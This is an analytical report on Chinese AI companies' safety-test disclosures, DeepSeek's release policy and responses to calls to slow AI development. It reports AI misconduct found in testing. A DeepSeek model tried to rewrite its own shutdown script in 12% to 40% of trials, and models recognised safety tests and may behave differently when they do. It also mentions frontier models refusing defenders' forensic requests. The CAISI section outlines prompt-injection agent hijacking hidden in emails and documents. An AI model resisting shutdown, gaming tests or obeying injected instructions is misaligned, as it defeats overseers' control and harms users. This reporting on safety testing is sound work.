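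## How much safety testing do the companies publish?

All four companies promised in December 2024 to red-team each model before releasing it. They didn't promise to publish the results, and they rarely have. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that it had looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found them for 31, or 3.6%. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story.

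The nine developers are Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and five start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The count covers only what they publish, so it can't show whether a company tests its models in private or whether the models are safe.

### What counted as a published result

SemiAnalysis looked at releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and counted only those that gave specific test results for a named model. The tests could cover harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to *Reuters* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ.

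The definition is fairly easy to meet, since a single privacy test would apparently be enough. The safety tests in Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2 report, which covered fraud and privacy among other things, seem to qualify. But the definition leaves out some real safety work. ByteDance's researchers tested Any-Depth Alignment, their method for stopping a harmful answer partway, on other companies' models and not on Doubao, so those results don't apply to any ByteDance release.

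The definition also leaves out hallucination, where a model makes things up. When Tencent announced its Hy4 model in November, it reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.95% in the preview version to 7.2%. Chinese testers often treat hallucination as a safety problem, so a count using their definition would probably include more results.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
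|---|---|---|
| Results published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results published, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no qualifying result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The figure of 16 comes from SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, and the 6 and the 13 come from subtraction. None of the summaries explains the 13. Most likely the developers described their safety work without giving results, or gave results that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to one model.

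Thorbecke (2026) writes in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by a published safety report". This overstates how much the companies reported, because only 1.1% had results by launch day, and one test result isn't a safety report.

SemiAnalysis may have overlooked some results, for example in the appendix of a Chinese technical paper. Even if it missed as many as it found, the share would be only about 7%.

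### What did the nine launch documents cover?

SecurityLab reports that four of the nine documents available at launch covered behavioural safety, and three covered the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. About one release in 286 therefore had a published test for either danger by launch day. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of them.

A behavioural test checks whether a model refuses, for example, to help someone make a poison, while a capability test checks whether its help would be useful. Users can learn a lot from behavioural tests of a closed model, because the developer controls the safeguards. Capability tests matter more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals and the model keeps its knowledge.

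SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests for all three of cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such tests, according to ПРАЙМ.

The comparison is fair for the most capable models, but ПРАЙМ doesn't give an American percentage to compare with the 3.6%. American companies also release small models and variants, so a count of all their models since 2021 would probably include many without their own safety results.

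### Results that arrive late

For the 16 models whose results came out after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A late result can still help a customer choose between models. If it reveals a problem in a closed model, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. Neither fix would reach existing copies of an open-weight model, which people may have had six weeks to download.

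Tencent's Hy4 is a good example of the problem, although Tencent later published more about it than Chinese companies usually do. Tencent (2026) released the weights of the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 preview on 28 August. It still had not published the system card when it announced the finished Hy4 on 4 November, so anyone could download the preview for at least 68 days before the card appeared.

### How small models drag down the share

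A company's score depends heavily on how many minor models it releases. For example, a hypothetical company that releases 20 models and publishes results for 2 of them scores 10%. A second that publishes results for 10 flagship models, but also releases 450 small variants without results, scores about 2%, even though it has published results for five times as many models.

Alibaba resembles the second company, at least in its number of models. It had more than 460 open Qwen models by September 2026. If SemiAnalysis counted them all separately, Qwen made up more than half of the sample. It is unclear from the summaries how SemiAnalysis counted different sizes of the same model, or versions that a developer had compressed to run on smaller computers.

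But variants can't fully explain the low share of releases with published results. If 460 of the releases were Alibaba's, and Alibaba published none of the 31 results (the assumption most favorable to the other eight companies), those eight would still have results for only 31 of 397 releases, or about 8%.

A count of flagship models alone would be better, but the nearest published figure is for reasoning models. These include many of the companies' most capable systems, though small models can reason too. SecurityLab reports that 93% of reasoning-model releases had no published test results, which is hardly better than for the sample as a whole.

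If each of the nine companies had launched ten flagships (an invented number), and all 31 results were for those 90 models, about a third of the flagships would have had published results, and only 10% would have had them by launch. The true figures are probably lower, because it's unlikely that every result was for a flagship.

The number of variants also makes it hard to compare start-ups with large companies, because a start-up with few releases would get a higher percentage than Alibaba if both published the same number of results. Zhipu, a start-up, had the best of the launch documents, but the summaries give only combined totals for all nine companies, so they don't show whether start-ups generally disclose more.

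### Does no published result mean no test?

ПРАЙМ's headline claims that Chinese AI giants "hide the truth" about safety tests, and SecurityLab's headline claims that China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. Both go well beyond the evidence. SecurityLab's own article points out that developers may have tested models internally without publishing anything, and China Economic Review adds a similar caution. Neither ПРАЙМ's nor China Economic Review's summary of the Reuters story includes a reply from any of the nine companies.

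The companies test more than they publish, because the results of the mandatory pre-launch assessment go to the regulator, not the public. Some of the 813 releases with no disclosure must therefore have been tested for illegal content and privacy.

The rules don't require developers to test for frontier risks or publish what they find, so a company that has published nothing on biological weapons may have tested its model carefully for that risk or not at all.

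Companies can have good reasons to keep some results private. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. That doesn't apply to a refusal rate or a list of the dangers the company tested for. A worse reason for withholding results is that customers and reporters are far more likely to notice a bad result than a missing one.

Cost is a weaker excuse for a large company, which can run elaborate tests when the subject is a selling point. For Hy4's launch, Tencent described a blind trial in which 213 financial professionals judged models on 579 tasks. Such a trial takes far more organisation than publishing a table of refusal rates. Tencent reported average scores of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek's model, and 2.68 for both Moonshot's and Zhipu's.

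Government policy also rewards speed. A state plan sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to SecurityLab. SemiAnalysis concludes that Chinese safety rules currently constrain services already in operation more than the development of frontier models. That seems right, but it may change. Thorbecke reports that officials recently announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, which could require companies to publish their safety testing.

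Readers can infer little about any one company from a missing safety test result, because nearly all the companies publish none for nearly all their models. A missing result will become more informative if more competitors start to publish.

### What the companies have published since the study

Some companies started publishing safety tests in the autumn of 2026. Tencent, as promised, published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had done this before. SemiAnalysis's totals don't include the card because it stopped counting on 15 September.

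The card would barely have changed them. With Hy4 added, 32 of 858 releases (3.7%) would have had published results. If the next ten flagships also had results, the share would reach only 4.8%. A percentage that goes back to 2021 is therefore a poor measure of recent progress. The share of new flagships with results on launch day would be much more informative.

Tencent also explains in part how it reduced Hy4's hacking skills. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in the training data, and Tencent says it used defensive security data. This approach is harder to undo than a trained refusal, though well-funded attackers could still teach the model the missing skills.

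In the same announcement, Tencent says that Hy4 is moving into "the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement". Hy4 worked with a system called Hyra 2.0 to improve the infrastructure for training smaller models with the same architecture. This is more limited than a model redesigning itself, but a model that works on training systems should still be tested for loss of control. Tencent says it emphasizes cybersecurity and biological safety.

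Other companies have disclosed less, or have disclosed something other than test results:

| Company | Recent disclosure | Published outside test that the company arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81-page system card for Hy4 | Yes, on frontier risks |
| Alibaba | New guardrails for its latest flagship; the more powerful version stays closed | None reported |
| Baidu | Announcement of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, with no section on safety | None reported |
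| ByteDance | A new safety department | None reported |
| DeepSeek | An outside assessment of V4 Pro | Yes, on loss of control |
| Moonshot | Reduced cyber capabilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | None reported |
| Zhipu | Security reviews before it released GLM-5.3's weights in stages | None reported |

Alibaba's guardrails and Moonshot's reduction in cyber capabilities are safeguards that may work well, but outsiders can't tell without test results. Alibaba's decision to keep its more powerful version closed is easier to check, and it does reduce risk. But it also lets Alibaba charge for access, so it isn't clear evidence of caution.

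Zhipu's staged release is a sensible compromise for an open model. It lets the company stop if a review finds a problem, but only before the full weights are out. Thorbecke's list of recent improvements doesn't include Baidu, ByteDance, or the start-ups MiniMax and StepFun.

### DeepSeek's outside assessment

DeepSeek commissioned an assessment with unusually clear terms. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek didn't review, revise or veto the findings. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the outcome.

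These terms deal with the most obvious ways a company could influence a test it pays for. DeepSeek still had some influence because it chose the tester, and Concordia sells advice on AI safety and may want more work from developers. But this is much better than a company testing its own models, and any of the four large companies could copy the arrangement.

Concordia did not publish the assessment until 26 November. The "0813" in the model's name probably means that the tested version dates from 13 August. If so, the assessment came 105 days later, two and a half times the median delay in the SemiAnalysis sample.

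### Why official Chinese tests reveal little about particular companies

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models. It published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, seven months after the benchmarking group SuperCLUE published a safety test, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI later judged CAICT's benchmark the best of three Chinese benchmarks for regular updates, partly because an industry alliance helps CAICT get companies to take part.

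CAICT's early question categories included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which sound like loss of control. But its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes. In the hallucination results in CAICT's 2025 governance report, all fifteen models made things up more than 10% of the time. These results are useful to people who rely on chatbots for facts, but they don't help estimate whether a model could assist an attack.

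In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymised most of the results. Readers therefore may not be able to tell whether a model that did badly was Qwen, Ernie or another one.

Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and CAICT can still tell each developer privately what to fix. But customers don't know to avoid the worst model, and a company with a good result gets no credit for it.

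Foreign governments also test Chinese models, and they have no reason to spare the companies embarrassment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent work for them. Zhipu had reported no results of its own on agent security.

CAISI's method shows what a serious test of this kind involves:

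1. It set up four malicious tasks for an attacker to attempt, and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents.
2. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, using one set of scenarios to find the attack that worked best for each combination of task and hiding place.
3. It then used the chosen attacks on a separate set of scenarios and measured how often the agent carried out the malicious task.

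Choosing the best attack for each model is realistic, because a real attacker would do the same. An average over all 31 attacks would make a model look safe if it resisted 30 and always failed against the last one. Using separate scenarios for the final measurement avoids overstating the strength of an attack that happened to suit the scenarios used to choose it. CAISI also tested American models under the same conditions for comparison. As an American government agency, it has an interest in the result, which is a good reason for it to publish the method.

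Thorbecke also describes tests of five top open-weight models, which she doesn't name, by a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University. The lab could already detect and measure some of the abilities that a loss of human control would require. These abilities are a reason to keep testing, but a model can have several of them and still be unable to escape human control.

None of these tests scores Qwen, Doubao, Hunyuan and Ernie on the same frontier-risk questions. So they aren't a sound basis for ranking the four companies by model safety, or for measuring how far each is from the American companies. Tencent has published the most, but its model isn't necessarily the safest.

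### Models that recognise a test

Even an independent test result may mislead if the model recognises the test. In June 2026 a lab called Neo Research reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise safety tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning, before answering, that the test scenario was probably fictional.

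*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months. The same problem therefore affects American companies' safety reports, even though they are longer.

A model's ability to detect tests could distort its results in either direction. It might refuse a dangerous request because it looks like a test, then help a real user who asks for the same thing. Or it might act recklessly because a scenario looks made up, when it would have been careful with a real company's files. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way in real use.

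This matters especially for DeepSeek, because Neo Research made its finding about V4 Pro five months before Concordia published its assessment of a version of that model. Loss of control is also the hardest risk to test realistically. Testers can ask a model a real chemistry question, but they have to simulate a chance to escape because a real one would be unsafe, and the model may not treat the simulation as real. Developers could make such results more believable by reporting how often the model mentioned being in a test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

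## Do the four companies differ from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other start-ups?

The four incumbents differ from the start-ups more over money and openness than over the dangers of AI, and neither group is clearly more careful. On 3 December 2026 the start-up DeepSeek published the conditions a new model must meet before the company releases its weights. None of the incumbents seems to have published anything as specific, though they have far more money and staff. But Tencent has published an 81-page system card, and ByteDance has set up a safety department.

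### Liang Wenfeng on AGI and openness

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. In an interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), reporters asked him why a fund would want to build language models. Liang replied that the models had no direct connection with finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next. The difficulty itself seems to have attracted him, whereas Robin Li justifies AI by its applications. DeepSeek still introduces itself as "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI" in a document about how it trains its models.

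The fullest record of Liang's recent views is a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, dated 20 May 2026. Huxiu published it in July, warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that software had transcribed and edited the text without separating the speakers. The details may be wrong, but the gist is believable. Bloomberg had reported in May that Liang was telling investors he would put AGI and open models ahead of quick revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*.

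Liang gives two reasons for openness in the transcript. One is that DeepSeek's vision, which he describes as goodwill towards the world, requires it. The other is commercial. He thinks AI could eventually account for about 10% of the economy, and that any company trying to keep all of that for itself would meet too much resistance to survive. In his view, giving some of it away improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. Robin Li predicted nearly the opposite in 2024, that a company that stayed six months ahead might take 70% of the market.

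Liang's commercial argument gives only limited support for open weights, because a company could share the benefits through low prices and still keep its weights private. His older argument supports them better. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity, he says open source is "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" and earns a company soft power.

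He also told the investors that Zhipu, a rival start-up, seemed to open its models because it had to. That is a competitor's opinion, but it suggests that start-ups can publish weights for different reasons.

Liang plans to reach AGI in stages, with robots as the last. DeepSeek worked on step-by-step reasoning in 2025 and moved on to agents in 2026. The next stage is continual learning, which would let a model build up experience as people do, instead of needing all the background again for every task. Models could then take over more human work and help develop better models, which would speed up AI research, according to 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026).

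Eddie Wu of Alibaba describes much the same route as Liang, from agents to models that learn and improve by themselves. Their main disagreement is that Wu thinks AI needs raw data from the physical world to surpass people, whereas Liang puts self-improvement before robot bodies. If Liang is right, self-improving AI doesn't depend on data from sensors in cars and factories, so there is less time to prepare for it.

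The "restraint" Liang often mentions in the transcript is about profits and side projects. Huxiu's summary of the meeting covers the company's vision, technical plans, prices, chips and organisation, but has no section on safety. On this evidence, Liang and Wu both told investors or customers to expect AI that improves itself, and neither spent much time on how to control it.

### A warning about jobs

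Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, was gloomier in public in November 2025, on a panel at Wuzhen with the "Six Little Dragons", a group of young technology companies that includes DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* covers the event. Reuters reported that Chen was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Chen expected AI to threaten some jobs within 5 to 10 years and perhaps the rest within 10 to 20, and thought technology companies would then have to act as defenders.

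Chen's statement is much closer to Pony Ma's "huge pain" remark than to a warning about weapons or loss of control, though Chen was more specific and gave dates.

DeepSeek's official statements covered a narrower range of risks at first. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reports that the company, in an earlier disclosure about its training data, warned about hallucination and abuse. By December 2026, DeepSeek was writing about biological attacks and models that people can't shut down.

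### DeepSeek's release rules

The new document is a 12-page summary of a policy on "systemic risk", which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with other companies' models separately in each area, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be the most dangerous one available for, say, hacking.

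| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines, a written record, and the committee's approval |

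DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release if the assessment finds the risk unacceptable, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The joint Chinese pledges don't include this promise. The promise also qualifies Liang's statement to the investors in May that DeepSeek would open even its strongest future models.

The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the downloaded weights. In its most useful rule, the company therefore promises to test every model without those filters before releasing its weights, and to approve the online service and the open weights separately.

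Concordia AI, the consultancy that assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the model gets it without the filters. DeepSeek published its policy a week after the assessment. It took its red-line categories from a framework that Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, so Concordia helped to supply both the standard and the test.

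*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) highlights a sensible distinction in DeepSeek's policy between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but rarely does is a different problem from one that often does. But a low tendency to deceive is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because retraining can change it.

The L1 rule lets one careless company lower the safety requirements for every other company. If a rival released an open model that gave real help with growing a dangerous virus, and DeepSeek's next model were slightly worse at this, DeepSeek's model would fall into the lowest tier and need only the standard assessment. A second dangerous model could still add risk, because it might be cheaper or easier to run, though DeepSeek could argue, as Baidu could about Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, that an attacker would use the rival's model anyway.

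The rule will probably be stricter in practice than it sounds. DeepSeek's models are often among the strongest open ones, so an improved model should usually reach at least L2 and go to the committee.

That committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. If each team sent one person, security would have one seat in seven, beside colleagues who want to ship the product. DeepSeek also promises to keep a model's evaluators independent of the people who release it, which helps. It relies on expert judgement and gives no numerical limits. It doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for top-tier models, but each model card will list the risks it considered and its reasons for releasing the model.

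DeepSeek counts help for defenders as a benefit of openness. *Virtual Fireside*, a commentary on Chinese AI, makes the strongest version of this argument. An attacker needs to be good at only one thing and can run a small model offline, whereas a defender has to cover everything and so gains more from a large model. *Virtual Fireside* cites an episode this year involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which commercial frontier models refused requests for forensic help. Defenders with a capable open model could have avoided that problem. The argument works better for hacking than for biology, because a company can patch its software in a day but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

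### Moonshot, Zhipu and the others

Other start-ups have taken less complete steps. For example, Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking abilities, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. MiniMax and StepFun don't seem to have announced anything similar.

Zhipu's Tang Jie also brought competitors together by convening the AGI-Next event. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu joined him in a discussion there, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang calls on the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and make competition with big firms fairer. His complaint is about business conditions, but big and small firms seemed to agree about the main worry. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that speakers from Alibaba,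 Tencent and Zhipu all warned in January that China lacked the resources to catch up with the American leaders.

### How the two groups compare

| | The four companies | The start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as a stated purpose | Yes for ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Yao; Alibaba aims for ASI; Baidu stresses applications | Yes at DeepSeek, ahead of revenue |
| Open weights | Alibaba and Baidu open some models and keep others closed; Tencent opened the Hy4 preview | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all opened leading models |
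| Frontier risks named | Biology and hacking at Tencent; CBRN weapons at ByteDance | Hacking, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control at DeepSeek |
| Safety staff | A department at ByteDance; a review committee at Tencent | An ethics committee at DeepSeek |
| Who answers for harm | The provider of a public service, by law | The same |

The four companies differ most clearly from the start-ups in how openly they release their models, though Alibaba has released more models than any start-up could. The four can be selective about what they release because they sell other things, while DeepSeek treats openness as part of its identity.

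The same law applies to both groups, but its effect depends on how a company releases its models. DeepSeek is legally responsible for its chatbot, just as ByteDance is for Doubao. But when a business builds a public product on downloaded weights, the business takes on most of the responsibility. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence and Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview under Apache 2.0, and both licences disclaim liability. A company of any size that gives away its best models is therefore responsible for a smaller share of what people do with them.

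### Do big companies have more to fear from regulators?

An incumbent that angers Beijing can lose a lot. afraw recalls what happened after Jack Ma's 2020 speech. Regulators investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York and fined it $1.2 billion, and new rules wiped out much of the private tutoring industry. Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, got into trouble for posting a Tang dynasty poem that people read as criticizing the state. Executives who lived through this had good reason to prefer slogans about responsibility to speculation about machines escaping control, and Tencent fits this pattern well.

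But start-ups can get into trouble too. According to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), DeepSeek told prospective investors in July 2026 that it was suspending its second funding round, days after the remarks attributed to Liang about competition with America went viral. It isn't clear that officials were involved. Still, once DeepSeek became famous, its founder couldn't speak freely to investors without consequences.

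Fear of regulators is also a weaker explanation for why some companies say little about frontier risk, now that the national framework discusses it. Baidu and Alibaba have as much to lose as Tencent but have said much less about the subject.

### Do they need AI to pay?

Robin Li's main concerns have been profits, applications and, lately, a bubble, which is unsurprising given that Baidu has shareholders and falling revenue. Liang says he wants only a reasonable profit. He told the investors that DeepSeek prices its models so that a server pays for itself in ten months. He also said that staff cheered in the company chat when DeepSeek once cut a price to a quarter of its previous level. By his account, customers would use nearly as many tokens at twice the current price, so DeepSeek is giving up a lot of revenue.

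A server that pays for itself in ten months and keeps earning at that rate for three years brings in about 3.6 times what it cost. Someone at the meeting wrote that the profit was too high, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

The bigger problem with this explanation is that a profitable parent can make research easier. ByteDance can tell its Seed Edge researchers to ignore half-yearly targets because Douyin and TikTok fund the company. Alibaba can afford Wu's plan for superintelligence for a similar reason. DeepSeek used to rely on Liang's own wealth, but it began raising outside money in 2026. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that its first round valued it at about $52 billion and that it faces growing pressure from larger domestic rivals. Liang thought annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. The Information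 (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $400 million or more, so it could be earning less than half of that.

Start-ups without another business may come under more pressure than the four companies to sell risky models. A three-month delay would annoy Tencent's shareholders, but it could put a small company out of business if it has to raise money again soon.

### Do start-ups need an AGI mission to recruit?

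Liang thinks DeepSeek differs from the four companies. He said the first few dozen employees wouldn't have joined a company that planned to get rich, and that keeping the team together was the only interest he couldn't compromise on. DeepSeek has no performance targets, and staff may spend at least half their time on research they choose themselves. But talking about AGI is also a cheap way to attract people whom ByteDance could pay more.

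But ByteDance makes almost the same offer through Seed Edge, and Tencent's Yao also talks about building an AGI organisation. Once everybody recruits this way, the mission no longer distinguishes the start-ups from the four companies. Liang admitted that the recent fundraising had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, which suggests that money matters even to people who join for the mission.

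Liang told investors that nobody had ever written down DeepSeek's vision and that each employee might understand it differently. This matters for safety because evaluators need to know in advance what counts as too dangerous. The December policy is a real change for a company that prided itself on running without written rules.

### Do stock markets make companies report on risk?

Tencent's chapter on responsible AI would probably be thinner if the Hong Kong exchange didn't require an annual report. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe the risks to their business in a prospectus, and an AI developer can hardly leave out the risk of lawsuits or new regulations.

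Those documents exist to protect investors, though. A company must warn buyers in its prospectus that a scandal could hurt the share price, but it doesn't have to disclose whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

The record doesn't support this explanation very well either. DeepSeek and ByteDance, which produced the release policy and the safety department, are private, while Baidu and Alibaba are listed and have published no comparable policy. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Zhipu had made its Seoul promise almost two years earlier. Its disclosures since listing have varied a lot from one model to the next, so being listed can't account for the difference.

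DeepSeek may provide another test, because it is considering a listing in Shanghai next year, according to The Information. It published its policy before any listing, but the prospect of one could still have encouraged it to publish, since investors like to see that a company has its risks under control.

### Who answered the call to slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

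Chinese executives had an obvious reason not to join in. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he supported export controls on advanced chips and stronger action against distillation. A Chinese executive who endorsed the essay would have seemed to endorse those positions too. Chinese developers were also already short of chips. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, about a tenth of what a leading American lab has. The News International reports that some analysts regard the export controls as a slowdown that America has imposed on China alone.

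The clearest reply from a Chinese company leader came from Xu Zhijun, rotating chairman of Huawei, which is neither one of the four nor a start-up. He said that people in China probably felt the risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry. He argued that Chinese developers should first catch up, and that once their models were good enough to make the dangers apparent, they would naturally reach the same judgement as the Americans. He added that development and risk control must be balanced and that AI must serve good ends, according to 快科技.

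Xu's argument holds for some dangers, since a model with little knowledge of biology can't help much with a pathogen. But the shutdown test is a counterexample, because a Chinese developer's model tried to avoid being switched off while, by Xu's account, Chinese companies were still catching up. His plan is also risky for open weights, because a company that discovers the danger only after reaching the frontier can't recall weights it has released.

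Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek developer, reached a similar conclusion for a much darker reason. In a WeChat post on 14 September, Liu wrote that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself, and that giving up or sabotaging DeepSeek's training would achieve nothing because other companies' models would keep improving. Liu concluded that everyone had to join a brutal arms race. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that the post got more than 100,000 views in two days, mainly because Liu compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Liu admitted was somewhat exaggerated. The next day Liu called the post a personal opinion and said that attacking Anthropic hadn't been the point.

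Liu's argument supports a coordinated slowdown. If each company races only because the others won't stop, they would all gain from an agreement they could trust. But Liu lacked that trust. He feared that a few companies, possibly including DeepSeek, would keep the best AI for themselves, and he wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap. Amodei, however, was proposing that the leading companies set the pace of AI development.

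The reports of China's reaction cited here don't quote Liang, the heads of the other start-ups, or the leaders of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance on the proposal, though they may have responded elsewhere. Ten days after the essay, Wu announced Alibaba's larger models and its 20-gigawatt target. In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its software for running models efficiently. One of its engineers, Gao Xi, said the aim was to bring AGI sooner, and that in AI "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek sounded as if it was slowing down, though both may think that better safety work can keep up.

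State media and analysts were much more outspoken. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, told Global Times that the American leaders wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that big firms can bear the cost of audits and tests more easily than small ones. If that is right, Alibaba and Tencent should favor expensive safety rules too, at least inside China, because Moonshot and StepFun would find them harder to afford, but there is no sign that either Alibaba or Tencent has asked for such rules.

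Global Times also accused Anthropic of not slowing its own work. The complaint was reasonable in September but is now out of date. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, 刘 reports.

The foreign ministry's answer was narrower than some headlines implied. Asked on 14 September about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger America, spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also presents his comment as a response about curbing China. Guo didn't deny that AI could escape control, and the national framework published the same day includes a warning about that risk.

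On 2 December the government adviser Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). The headline of Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* calls such speakers "Chinese leaders", but Gao runs a research laboratory in Shenzhen and doesn't speak for any of these companies.

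### How much does the type of company matter?

Chinese start-ups are more likely than the country's large technology companies to open their best models and to talk about AGI before profit. But knowing that a company is a start-up tells us very little about whether it tests for biological risk or has decided when to hold a model back. On those questions, Tencent and DeepSeek are closer to each other than Tencent is to Baidu, another large company, or DeepSeek is to StepFun, another start-up.

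Timing predicts more than company type does. ByteDance's department, Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's policy all appeared within three months of the new national framework and the American warnings. The large companies and the start-ups were reacting to the same events, and probably to each other. DeepSeek's policy came less than two years after R1, and almost nothing Liang said in between suggested it was coming.

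A company's concern about risk may also depend on how good its models are. Baidu has fallen behind, so it has less reason to worry that Ernie will be the first open model to help with an attack. That would fit Xu's argument that companies grow more concerned as their models become more capable. Alibaba is the exception. Its models are among China's best and its chief executive expects superintelligence, but it has not said at what point it would stop.
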